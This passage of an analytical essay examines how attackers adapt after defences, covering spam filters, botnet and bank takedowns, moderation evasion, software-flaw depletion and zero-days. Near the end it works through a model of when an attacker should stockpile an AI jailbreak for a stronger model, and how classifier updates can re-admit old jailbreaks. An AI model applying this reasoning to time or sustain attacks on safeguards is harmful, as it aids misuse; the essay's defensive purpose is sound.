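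Setting uncertain cases aside helped DREBIN but made MaMaDroid slightly worse, presumably because MaMaDroid was often confident when it was wrong. The apps set aside also still have to be checked. Checking DREBIN's 10,283 uncertain apps by hand would take about 129 days, and in the meantime users would have to wait or risk using them unchecked.

Labels also take time to become reliable. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before accepting that a file was harmless, because antivirus products often detect new malware late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that these verdicts stabilize only after about a year. A defender who retrains every month therefore has to use some labels that will later prove wrong. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) proposes training on predicted future malware instead, on the grounds that malware authors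 tend to make small, easy changes that a defender can partly foresee.

A defender can also run a suspicious program in a sealed-off test environment and watch what it does. Rewriting malware's code doesn't change its purpose. Rewritten ransomware, for example, still has to lock files. Unit 42 and Arctic Wolf both found that AI-written malware could be detected by its behaviour. *Moirae* combines AI agents with this kind of observation, and its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent from 2017 to 2021 without retraining. That result may overstate how well it detects unfamiliar malware, because if the models behind the agents were trained on material published after 2021, their training data could have included information about the malware in the test.

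Watching how a program behaves takes more time and computing power than reading its file, and some malware stays inactive until certain conditions are met. *Moirae* caught only about 77 percent of the malicious apps from 2021, partly because some of them did nothing harmful while the system was monitoring them.

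## Spam filters and content moderation

Researchers studying malware have trouble separating deliberate evasion from ordinary changes in software. Spam is easier to analyse because a spammer's aims and constraints are simple. The message has to reach an inbox and still sell something, and each disguise takes a little effort. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They argue that a filter designed only to keep up with changing mail will fall short, because the way the mail changes depends on the filter.

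### A game between a filter and a spammer

The filter in their study gives each word a score:

score(word) = ln[P(word | spam) / P(word | genuine)]

If "pills" appears in 20 percent of spam and 1 percent of genuine mail, it scores ln 20, or about 3. If "agenda" appears in 1 percent of spam and 10 percent of genuine mail, it scores about −2.3. The filter adds up the scores and blocks a message whose total is above a threshold. A spammer can therefore get a message about pills through by adding enough words like "agenda". In the main experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for each delivered spam and loses 1 for each added word, so adding more than about 20 words isn't worthwhile.

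Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital receives 100 spam messages a day offering free pills. It also receives two genuine messages about free pills, both of which contain the words "meeting" and "agenda". The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam it lets through and loses 10 for each genuine message it blocks. A lenient rule blocks messages about free pills unless they contain both innocent words, while a strict rule blocks them all. The filter's daily score depends on what the spammer does:

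| | Spammer sends plain spam | Spammer adds both innocent words |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | 102 | −98 |
| Strict rule | 80 | 80 |

The lenient rule is better against plain spam, but the strict rule is better once the spammer adds the two words. Under the strict rule the extra words achieve nothing, so the spammer stops adding them, and the lenient rule is better again. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. If the filter is lenient 10 percent of the time, the extra words gain the spammer 2 points on average, which equals the 2 points the spammer loses by adding them. If the spammer adds them to 11 percent of messages, both rules score 80.

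Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that anticipates the spammer's best reply, using 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spams. When the simulated spammer added words chosen to beat the ordinary filter, that filter missed all 481. The anticipating filter missed only 93 and blocked no genuine messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the anticipating filter missed 164.

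These results overstate how well the anticipating filter would do in practice, because it had exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither side's strategy stabilized. The filter began to treat innocent words as suspicious when the spammer used them heavily, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then learned to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. A defender who stopped guarding against a trick because it had disappeared would give the attacker a reason to use it again.

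### McColo

A defender can also attack the equipment that spammers rely on. McColo was a Californian hosting firm whose customers included the operators of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam. On 11 November 2008, its two internet providers cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009).

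Spamhaus, which publishes lists of known spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent. Other reported falls ranged from 5 to 90 percent. The lowest figures probably came from organisations that counted spam only after such lists had removed much of it.

Spam began to rise again within two weeks and took four months to reach its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google placed the full recovery in the second half of March 2009, while the security firm MessageLabs placed it in February. Partway through the recovery, eWeek's *Google* reported that spam had fallen 70 percent overnight and had since risen by 156 percent. A rise of that size from that low would bring spam to about 77 percent of its old level.

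If spam fell by 60 percent, stayed there for two weeks and then rose steadily for three and a half months, the shutdown prevented about 40 days' worth of spam. That is a substantial benefit, even though the lull was temporary, like the one after the Emotet takedown.

*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) finds that 87 percent of the regions that sent spam saw some reduction after the shutdown and that there were fewer spammers, but the total volume of spam recovered. If that is right, the remaining spammers were each sending more on average. eWeek reported that Google's Amanda Kleha thought spammers were also changing their methods to avoid another such shutdown. If they were, cutting off a single hosting firm would achieve less the second time.

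### Banks that are hard to replace

Spammers found new hosting easily because it was cheap. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something spammers could not replace so easily. The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. This let them trace each sale from the email to the bank that received the money.

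Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. A concentrated service is a good target only if it is also hard to replace. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised web domains, but spammers could easily have switched to another registrar and bought new domains in bulk for less than a dollar each. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying the goods for four more months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

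Savage (2013), a member of the same research team, wrote that shutting down domains and websites is unlikely ever to work because replacing them costs less than the profit a spammer expects. Banks were the major exception, partly because they hold back some of a risky seller's revenue to cover refunds and fines, and the seller can lose all the withheld money if its account closes.

Suppose an online shop takes in $10,000 a day, $1,500 of it profit, opening a bank account costs $10,000, and the bank holds back 10 percent of revenue. (These figures are invented, except for the 10 percent.) If the bank closes the account after 30 days and keeps the money it held back, the shop is left with $5,000, which is its $45,000 profit minus the $30,000 the bank kept and the $10,000 for opening the account. If the account lasts only 15 days, the shop loses $2,500. Buying a new $1 domain every day would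 cost only $30 a month.

Brand owners soon tried this approach. They bought goods from the illegal shops, identified the banks involved and complained through Visa and MasterCard. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 sales programmes over two years and recorded what happened after a seller stopped using an account:

| Next step | 185 accounts without complaints | 48 accounts with complaints |
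|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to new banks. Sellers of pirated software fared worse than pharmacies. No later purchase succeeded in 6 of the 16 software cases, compared with 4 of the 32 pharmacy cases. These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support them. One software programme told its partners in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a forum member soon wrote that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit the software company behind the campaign with pursuing every programme and every new account.

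The pharmacies faced less systematic pressure and had more ways to respond. Many disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and by the end of the study nearly 70 percent of their transactions carried a false category. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers. One seller complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions so that the brand owner would have no grounds to complain. Attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin had failed by 2012, but that depended on which payment methods buyers would use at the time.

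Pressure on banks also works only if the banks lose more from fines than they earn from the business. WUSF (2016) reported that McCoy, in a later investigation of counterfeit goods, had traced 97 percent of the cases to three large Chinese banks. When the banks closed the sellers' accounts, the sellers returned, often with the same web address and the same bank. Visa's fines started at $5,000 and reached $200,000 for repeat offences. McCoy said Visa could not push much harder because the banks also brought it a lot of legitimate business.

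### Altered tags on Instagram

People also evade rules when there is no money at stake. In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some tags used to share content promoting eating disorders, and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) found that users got around the limits by misspelling the tags, and that the misspellings became more elaborate over time. The communities that used the misspelled tags showed 15 to 30 percent more participation and support for eating disorders.

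Posts with altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, tracked altered spellings of tags across more than two million posts. The altered spellings became more common and moved further from the originals. Newcomers adopted the most extreme versions, and posts that used them received more likes. Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive spelling helps online communities build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. An altered tag may therefore have been worth more to its users than the original, even apart from getting past the search limits, whereas the spam game treats disguise itself only as a disadvantage.

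These results count against any claim that users gave up once Instagram limited the original tags, but they don't prove that the limits increased the total amount of harmful content. People who bother to learn an unusual spelling are probably more committed than average, so their posts might have attracted more engagement anyway. The limits may also have kept casual users from coming across the content, which engagement with altered tags can't measure.

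The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to support organisations when someone selected a tag. Instagram could also suggest search terms related to recovery. Either change would give users less reason to invent new spellings and would keep the people most at risk within reach of help.

### Banned forums on Reddit

Reddit got the opposite result in 2015 when it closed two hateful forums. One was for mocking fat people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and the other was racist and had more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied 22,211 users of the first forum and 3,347 of the second. They matched each user with someone who posted in similar forums and had a similar account age, reputation score and number of posts. They then compared how often the two groups used words typical of the banned forums.

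| Change after the ban | Fat-shaming forum | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in hate speech between users and their matches, hand-checked word list | −91% | −81% |
| The same gap, automatic word list | −82% | −59% |
| Users who stopped posting (matched users) | 21% (10%) | 19% (16%) |

The users who stayed posted about as much as the users they were matched with. Many moved to other parts of Reddit, but the ban did not significantly increase hate speech there. Some users set up replacement forums, but Reddit banned them or they died out within weeks.

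The Instagram studies suggest one reason for caution. The word lists came from posts written before the ban, so if users had switched to new insults or altered spellings, measured hate speech would have fallen even if their behaviour had not changed. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their lists miss some hate speech. A complete switch in vocabulary seems unlikely, though, because Reddit closed two forums and did not ban particular words elsewhere.

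In June 2020, Reddit closed thousands of hateful forums at once, a much larger action than in 2015, but did not ban their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, examined nearly all comments on the site and concluded that closing toxic forums can reduce hate speech without reducing how much people use the site. This makes it less likely that the 2015 result applied only to two forums.

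Neither result covers people who left Reddit, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues warn that the 2015 ban may have moved the behaviour to other sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) follows two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts after the move, but users in one of them, a community of Donald Trump supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A community can therefore shrink while what each member posts becomes more severe, and a platform that monitors only its own site will miss both changes.

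### What removal figures measure

Large platforms rarely publish studies like these, but they often report how much they remove. Meta said in July 2025 that it had taken down about 10 million Facebook profiles that year for impersonating well-known content creators. In August it said WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of the year. These figures show that abuse and enforcement both happen on a very large scale, but not whether attack pressure is rising.

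Removals equal attempts multiplied by the share the platform catches. Suppose scammers open a million accounts in one year and a platform removes 60 percent of them. The next year they open 800,000 and it removes 90 percent. Removals rise from 600,000 to 720,000, although attempts fell and the number of surviving accounts dropped from 400,000 to 80,000. If scammers had instead opened 1.1 million accounts in the second year and the platform had caught 50 percent, removals would have fallen to 550,000 while attempts and surviving accounts both increased.

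The count also depends on which attackers a defence catches. At the British internet provider that Clayton studied, one defence rejected email sent to addresses that did not exist. It stopped 900,000 messages on some days before the McColo shutdown and about 50,000 a day afterwards, a fall of up to 94 percent. Spam as a whole fell by much less, evidently because the botnets that McColo hosted had been sending a large share of the crude, easily blocked spam. Anyone who used that defence's removals to track attackers would have thought almost all of them had gone.

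A count of removed accounts gives each account equal weight, whether it is one of a thousand that a script opened in an hour or a convincing profile that a fraudster ran for a year. Estimates of how much abuse users still see are more useful than removal counts, but neither measures attack pressure.

### Profit, the cost of return and substitutes

Whether attackers come back depends mainly on what they gain by returning, how much money and effort it takes, and whether an alternative would work as well.

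| Action | Gain from returning | Cost of returning | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo shutdown | Spam income | Low: new hosting | Many hosting firms | Spam recovered in four months |
| Complaints about pirated software | Sales income | High: lost funds, repeated closures | Few willing banks | Many programmes closed |
| Complaints about online pharmacies | Sales income | Moderate to high | Other banks, false categories, generic drugs | Most found new banks |
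| Instagram tag limits | Contact with like-minded people | Almost none: a new spelling | Unlimited spellings | Evasion spread |
| Reddit forum bans | An audience | High: rebuilding a large forum | Other forums and sites | Hate speech on Reddit fell |

Profit alone does not explain these differences. Spammers, pharmacies and software pirates all made money, but only the pirates faced an opponent who kept closing their new accounts before they could recover their costs. Members of the two Reddit forums didn't need to earn anything, yet many left or changed their behaviour. An audience of 150,000 is hard to gather again, especially when the platform closes each replacement forum while it is still small.

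Instagram and Reddit also removed different things. Instagram left the community and its posts in place and only made the label harder to use. One user could invent a new label, and others could easily copy it. A Reddit user could invent a new forum name just as easily, but it was useless until thousands of others found it. The same difference in how easily a target can be replaced helps explain why Levchenko and colleagues preferred to target banks rather than web domains, although a few companies dominated both.

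When attackers leave a service, where they go depends on the available substitutes. A pharmacy that changes banks is still in business, a hateful community that moves to its own website may still harm people, and users whom AI companies ban may carry on with another model.

Returning can also become easier over time. Spammers adjusted their methods after McColo, and pharmacies learned to screen out investigators' purchases, so each defence became less effective against people who had already survived it. Cheaper automation has a similar effect. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues describe, a spammer who gains 20 points from a delivery gives up on any message that needs more than about 20 added words. If software halves the points lost per added word, the limit rises to about 40, and messages the spammer had given up on become worth sending again, even though the filter has not changed.

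## Whether patching uses up the supply of software flaws

An attacker whose software flaw is patched has to find a different one, whereas a spammer who loses a web domain can buy another for a dollar. The supply of flaws looks finite, because a program contains a limited amount of code with a limited number of mistakes. Once its maker corrects a mistake, nobody can use it against an updated copy. If makers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers should find fewer each year, until searching is no longer worth the effort. This is the strongest argument that vulnerabilities run out, and it is the reasoning behind Mozilla's statement that the defects in Firefox are finite.

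### What depletion should look like

Suppose a program has 100 flaws at release, and each remaining flaw has a 2 percent chance of discovery every month. Searchers find two in the first month. After 34 months half the flaws are gone and searchers find about one a month, and after ten years about nine are left. A standard model of software reliability describes this pattern as

rate of discovery = N × b × e^(−bt)

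where N is the number of flaws at release, b is the monthly rate at which searchers find any particular flaw, and t is the number of months since release.

However, b depends on how hard people search. If half the searchers leave, reports fall by half at once, although every flaw is still there. The reverse happened at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After a severe flaw called Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014, activity on the project tripled, and by the end of 2016 the project had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known flaws may only mean that a project makes little effort to find them.

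In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software. The number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that flaws had become scarce or that fewer people were working on them.

### Rescorla's doubt and the OpenBSD study

In a May 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that the supply of flaws was being depleted and could not confirm it. He started with 1,678 flaws listed in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and counted those found in each quarter after the release of Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Neither a linear nor an exponential fit showed a significant decline for any of the four. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared,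 from 1997 to 2000, and the rate of discovery declined clearly only for the 1999 group.

Rescorla's results are consistent with either slow depletion or no depletion. When he pooled all the flaws he could date, he found a decline with a half-life of about two and a half years. Pooling exaggerates depletion, though, because his data ended in 2003, so a program released in 2000 had not existed long enough for anyone to find a five-year-old flaw in it.

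Rescorla cared about this because publishing a flaw helps attackers who would never have found it themselves. In his model, publication reduces harm only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, C_private is the harm attackers do while they keep it secret, and C_public is the harm they do after everyone knows. If secret use would cost $25 million and public use $100 million (invented figures), p has to exceed 80 percent. If the pool of flaws is very large, p is close to zero.

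A critic objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied, in a mailing-list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that the rate of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 conference paper, Ozment and Schechter used better data. They searched the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system, to establish when each flaw was introduced and when developers repaired it. OpenBSD's developers have long prioritised security, which makes it a favourable case for finding depletion.

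The study covers 140 flaws identified between May 1998 and November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter also fitted a model in which the average gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. They estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 in the code after seven and a half years of work by an unusually careful team.

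This is the best evidence that patching can use up flaws, but it has the same weakness as the other counts, because Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were searching, for how long or with what skill. Reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in the old code.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 onwards. The number of flaws per million lines of code generally fell in both programs. But newly written code did not steadily improve, so developers were still adding flaws while they removed old ones. The latest releases may also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

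Such figures can miss many flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws found by one AI-assisted search. Shi and colleagues' total averages about 180 flaws a year, so if the two counts are comparable, that search found about a year and a half's worth.

### How long secret flaws last

Public records leave out the flaws that attackers keep to themselves. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained private records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw for which no public fix exists. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

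The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after their discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years.

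Low rediscovery suggests that the pool is large. Suppose a spy agency secretly holds 100 flaws in a program, and other people find six of them over the next year. If all flaws are equally easy to find, those people have probably found about 6 percent of all the flaws in the program. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, removing half the flaws would take almost 12 years, even if nobody added any. The average life of 6.9 years suggests that half would be gone sooner, in about five years, if the chance of discovery stays constant. Both rates are slow compared with the three weeks an attacker needs, and the attacker needs only one flaw.

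Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who find flaws for private use may look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report them, which could also explain the low overlap. In that case, the public could have found nearly all the flaws it knows how to find but few of the others. The total pool would be smaller than the calculation implies, but attackers would still have plenty of flaws to use.

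Patching can make attacks expensive long before flaws run out. Another RAND report estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost one programme between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will last.

### Flaws that attackers used before a fix existed

If flaws were becoming scarce, we might expect attackers to use fewer zero-days. Google counts the zero-days it knows attackers have exploited and revises the totals as it learns of more.

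| Year | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 106 |
| 2022 | 41 | 63 |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | |

The earlier counts for 2021 and 2022 come from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). The figures for those years rose after Google began compiling its reports jointly with Mandiant, a security firm it owns. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives 106 for 2021, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) cites 63 for 2022. The newest figures come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

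The later counts show no lasting decline, but they are a poor measure of how many flaws remain. A total can rise because flaws are easy to find, or because better defences force attackers to use more of them. In 2025 some attacks on phones needed a chain of three or more flaws, which pushed the total up. A total can fall because flaws are scarce, or because attackers do just as well with phishing and old flaws that users haven't patched.

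The targets of zero-day attacks have changed more than the total number. Browsers accounted for 26 of the 69 zero-days in Google's first count for 2021, but for less than 10 percent in 2025, when business software and equipment reached a record 48 percent. Charrier and colleagues take the decline in browsers' share as a sign that browser makers' defences are working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding. If the defences did work, they made usable flaws scarcer in browsers and displaced attackers to other targets, where they still found enough flaws.

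Many exploited flaws are also close variants of flaws already reported or fixed. Google classes 17 of the 41 zero-days (41 percent) in its first count for 2022 as variants of publicly known flaws, up from 25 percent in 2020. It warns that part of the increase may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants.

Stone (2022), then on Google's Project Zero security team, examined the first 18 zero-days of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. One iPhone patch checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers fixed a flaw in Apple's WebKit browser engine in 2013 but accidentally restored it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022.

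When a flaw is published and its patch is incomplete, attackers know where to look for variants and find them faster. This conflicts with the simple depletion model, in which each discovery leaves one fewer flaw and makes the rest no easier to find.

### AI search and the PHP flaws of October 2026

AI tools can help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. In the example with 100 flaws, suppose defenders find each remaining flaw at a rate of 2 percent a month and attackers at 0.5 percent. Attackers find 20 of the flaws first, and after 28 months one side or the other has found half of the 100. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, attackers still find 20 flaws first, but half of the 100 are found in under three months.

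The flaws would therefore run out sooner, but only if developers stopped adding them. Suppose they add one a month. At the original speed, the pool eventually settles at 40 flaws, where discoveries match additions. At ten times the speed, it settles at four. Attackers still find a fifth of the new flaws first, or about one every five months, because their share depends on their speed relative to defenders. If developers use AI to write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the pool returns to 40 and attackers are first to find a new flaw about twice a month.

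Repairs may not speed up as much as searches do. If a fix takes a month to reach users, attackers searching at the original speed have a 0.5 percent chance of finding the same flaw in that time. Of the 80 flaws that defenders find first, attackers would find an average of 0.4 before the fixes reach users. At ten times the speed, they would find about four. Attackers can also study a released patch to work out what it fixes, as the automated system that Google described in November 2026 did.

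The PHP flaws of October 2026 led to a race of this kind. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

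AI search helped defenders here by leading to the repair of two dangerous flaws. Five days without a wave of attacks is encouraging, but it is a short time. The chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics software in October 2022, and Google discovered in November that attackers were using it. Android did not include the fix until April 2023.

AI might also raise the rate of rediscovery. If attackers and defenders search with similar models, they may find the same flaws, so each fix would be more likely to remove one an attacker was using. Google saw signs of more frequent rediscovery as early as 2022, though it could not measure the rate. More rediscovery would strengthen the case for depletion, and secret stockpiles would not last as long as they did in Ablon and Bogart's data.

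### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

People who stockpile software flaws can choose when to use them, and so can people with a jailbreak. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* compares the risk that the jailbreak stops working with the extra help a later model could give.

Let Δ be the delay in months, h the half-life of the jailbreak, and τ the time in which model capability doubles. The chance that the jailbreak still works after the delay is 2^(−Δ/h). Each doubling of capability adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 1 + Δ/τ later if it still works. The expected value is

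U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best delay, set the derivative to zero. This gives (ln 2/h) × (1 + Δ/τ) = 1/τ, and therefore

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative. Because h/ln 2 is the average life of the jailbreak, the attacker should wait for that average life minus one doubling time.

The post sets τ to 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the attacker does best to wait 13 months before using it. By then the jailbreak has only a 47 percent chance of still working, but the expected value is 1.9 times that of using it at once. Waiting increases the expected value only when the half-life is longer than about three months, so an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of two months should use it immediately.

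The 13-month answer is sensitive to the assumptions behind it:

| Assumption, with h = 12 and τ = 4.3 | Best delay |
|---|---|
| As in the post | 13 months |
| The attacker also has a 5% chance each month of losing the opportunity, for example through arrest | 5 months |
| The value stops rising after one doubling of capability | 4.3 months |
| The value doubles whenever capability doubles | No limit: waiting always pays |

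The post acknowledges that value may level off or grow faster than it assumes. It also assumes that attackers plan ahead, and says it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks. It presents no direct evidence of these stockpiles, which their owners would want to hide.

The formula also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. Someone who could use it today without making its discovery more likely would have no reason to save it. The argument therefore applies best to attacks that a developer would notice, such as a large campaign of similar requests.

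A jailbreak's half-life matters most, and nobody has measured it for secret jailbreaks. In the formula, the chance of survival falls smoothly, but a new model often comes with new safeguards, so the release an attacker is waiting for may itself break the jailbreak. Older cyber jailbreaks stopped producing working exploits on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI knew about them and could defend against them, so a secret one might last longer.

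Even without stockpiles, stronger models may attract stronger attackers. The post suggests that some people with the skills to build good jailbreaks don't bother because current models are too weak for their purposes. They would start attacking once a model became useful to them, and records of past attacks would not include them.

### Removing a fault and moving a boundary

A software patch can remove a defined fault. A programmer can identify the line that fails to check a number against a limit, correct it, and test values on both sides of that limit. Google calls a patch complete if it is correct, meaning that nobody can exploit the flaw any more, and comprehensive, meaning that it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Vendors often fall short of this, as the variants show, but they can say what a complete repair would be.

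Updating a classifier moves the boundary between the requests it blocks and the requests it allows, rather than correcting a faulty line of code. The update may stop a reported jailbreak and many similar ones, but other harmful wordings can still get through. It can also block more harmless requests, as happened when Anthropic retrained a classifier on newer attacks. It may let through a wording that the old version stopped, so developers need to replay old attacks after each update, much as Stone recommends regression tests for software.

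The depletion argument is therefore weaker for jailbreaks than for software. In the reliability model, N is the number of separate faults, and each repair reduces it by one. Jailbreaks overlap and have no clear boundaries between them, so a developer that has blocked 200 of them cannot subtract 200 from a total. It can instead measure whether skilled attackers now take longer to find the next one.

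Classifier updates do have two advantages over software patches. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update the safeguards for every user at once, so no one has to wait as Android users did. The company also doesn't have to publish the change, which gives attackers less to study. Neither advantage applies to a model that people can download and run themselves, because the developer cannot force an update on their copies.

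## How a safety case can allow for stronger attackers

A developer that cannot count the jailbreaks left in its model can still estimate how fast attackers are improving. Cryptographers have made such estimates for decades. A bank that encrypts a record today may need it to stay secret for 20 years, and by then code-breakers will have faster computers and better methods. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) gives a formula, based on this kind of forecast, for the key length needed in any year up to 2050.

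### Key lengths that come with a date

An encryption key is a secret number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Lenstra and Verheul start from DES, an encryption standard from 1977 with a 56-bit key, and assume that it was strong enough for business use until 1982. From then on they let the attacker grow. A dollar buys twice as much computing power every 18 months, and attackers' budgets double every ten years. A key that has to last until year y therefore needs

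bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10)

which adds about 0.77 bits a year. For a record that must stay secret until 2020, the formula gives 85.1 bits, rounded up to 86.

RSA, another widely used system, is safe only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Mathematicians keep finding better ways to do this, so Lenstra and Verheul add a third rate of growth. They assume that new methods will halve the work every 18 months, roughly the rate of the previous 25 years. They knew of no comparable progress against elliptic-curve systems but did not trust that to last, so they give one key length that assumes no progress and another that assumes progress as fast as for RSA, and leave the choice to the reader.

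| Secret until | Ordinary key (bits) | RSA key (bits) | Elliptic curve, no progress (bits) | Elliptic curve, progress as for RSA (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70 | 952 | 132 | 132 |
| 2020 | 86 | 1,881 | 161 | 188 |
| 2040 | 101 | 3,214 | 191 | 244 |

Lenstra and Verheul also allow for attacks better than the best published one. The largest RSA key publicly broken by 1999 had 512 bits, but they call it naive to conclude that 1,024 bits would be safe for long, because secret work is probably years ahead. They consider it unwise to rely on obstacles that attackers happened to face at the time, such as the difficulty of dividing one step of the factoring method among many computers.

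Forecasts like these can be checked against machines that were later designed or built. Starting from a 1980 design for a DES-breaking machine, the formula predicts that a $1 million machine in 1993 would need about six hours per key. An engineer's detailed design from that year needed 3.5 hours. For 1998, the formula predicts 4.6 hours for a $130,000 machine, but the one engineers built took 112. The forecast slightly underestimated attackers in the first case and far overestimated them in the second. Lenstra and Verheul attribute the second error to the project's small size.

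Official advice on key lengths now often comes with an end date. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists the advice of several agencies. The US standards institute NIST accepts 2,048-bit RSA keys until 2030, while the German agency BSI asks for 3,000 bits and its advice runs only to 2026. A safety case for an AI model could carry a similar end date.

### HAWK and the limits of smooth forecasts

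Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a system far weaker than expected. In the 1980s, a new type of attack had suddenly broken a popular family of encryption schemes based on the knapsack problem, which nobody could have predicted from trends in computing power.

Something similar happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let the recipient of a message check who sent it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The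 researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

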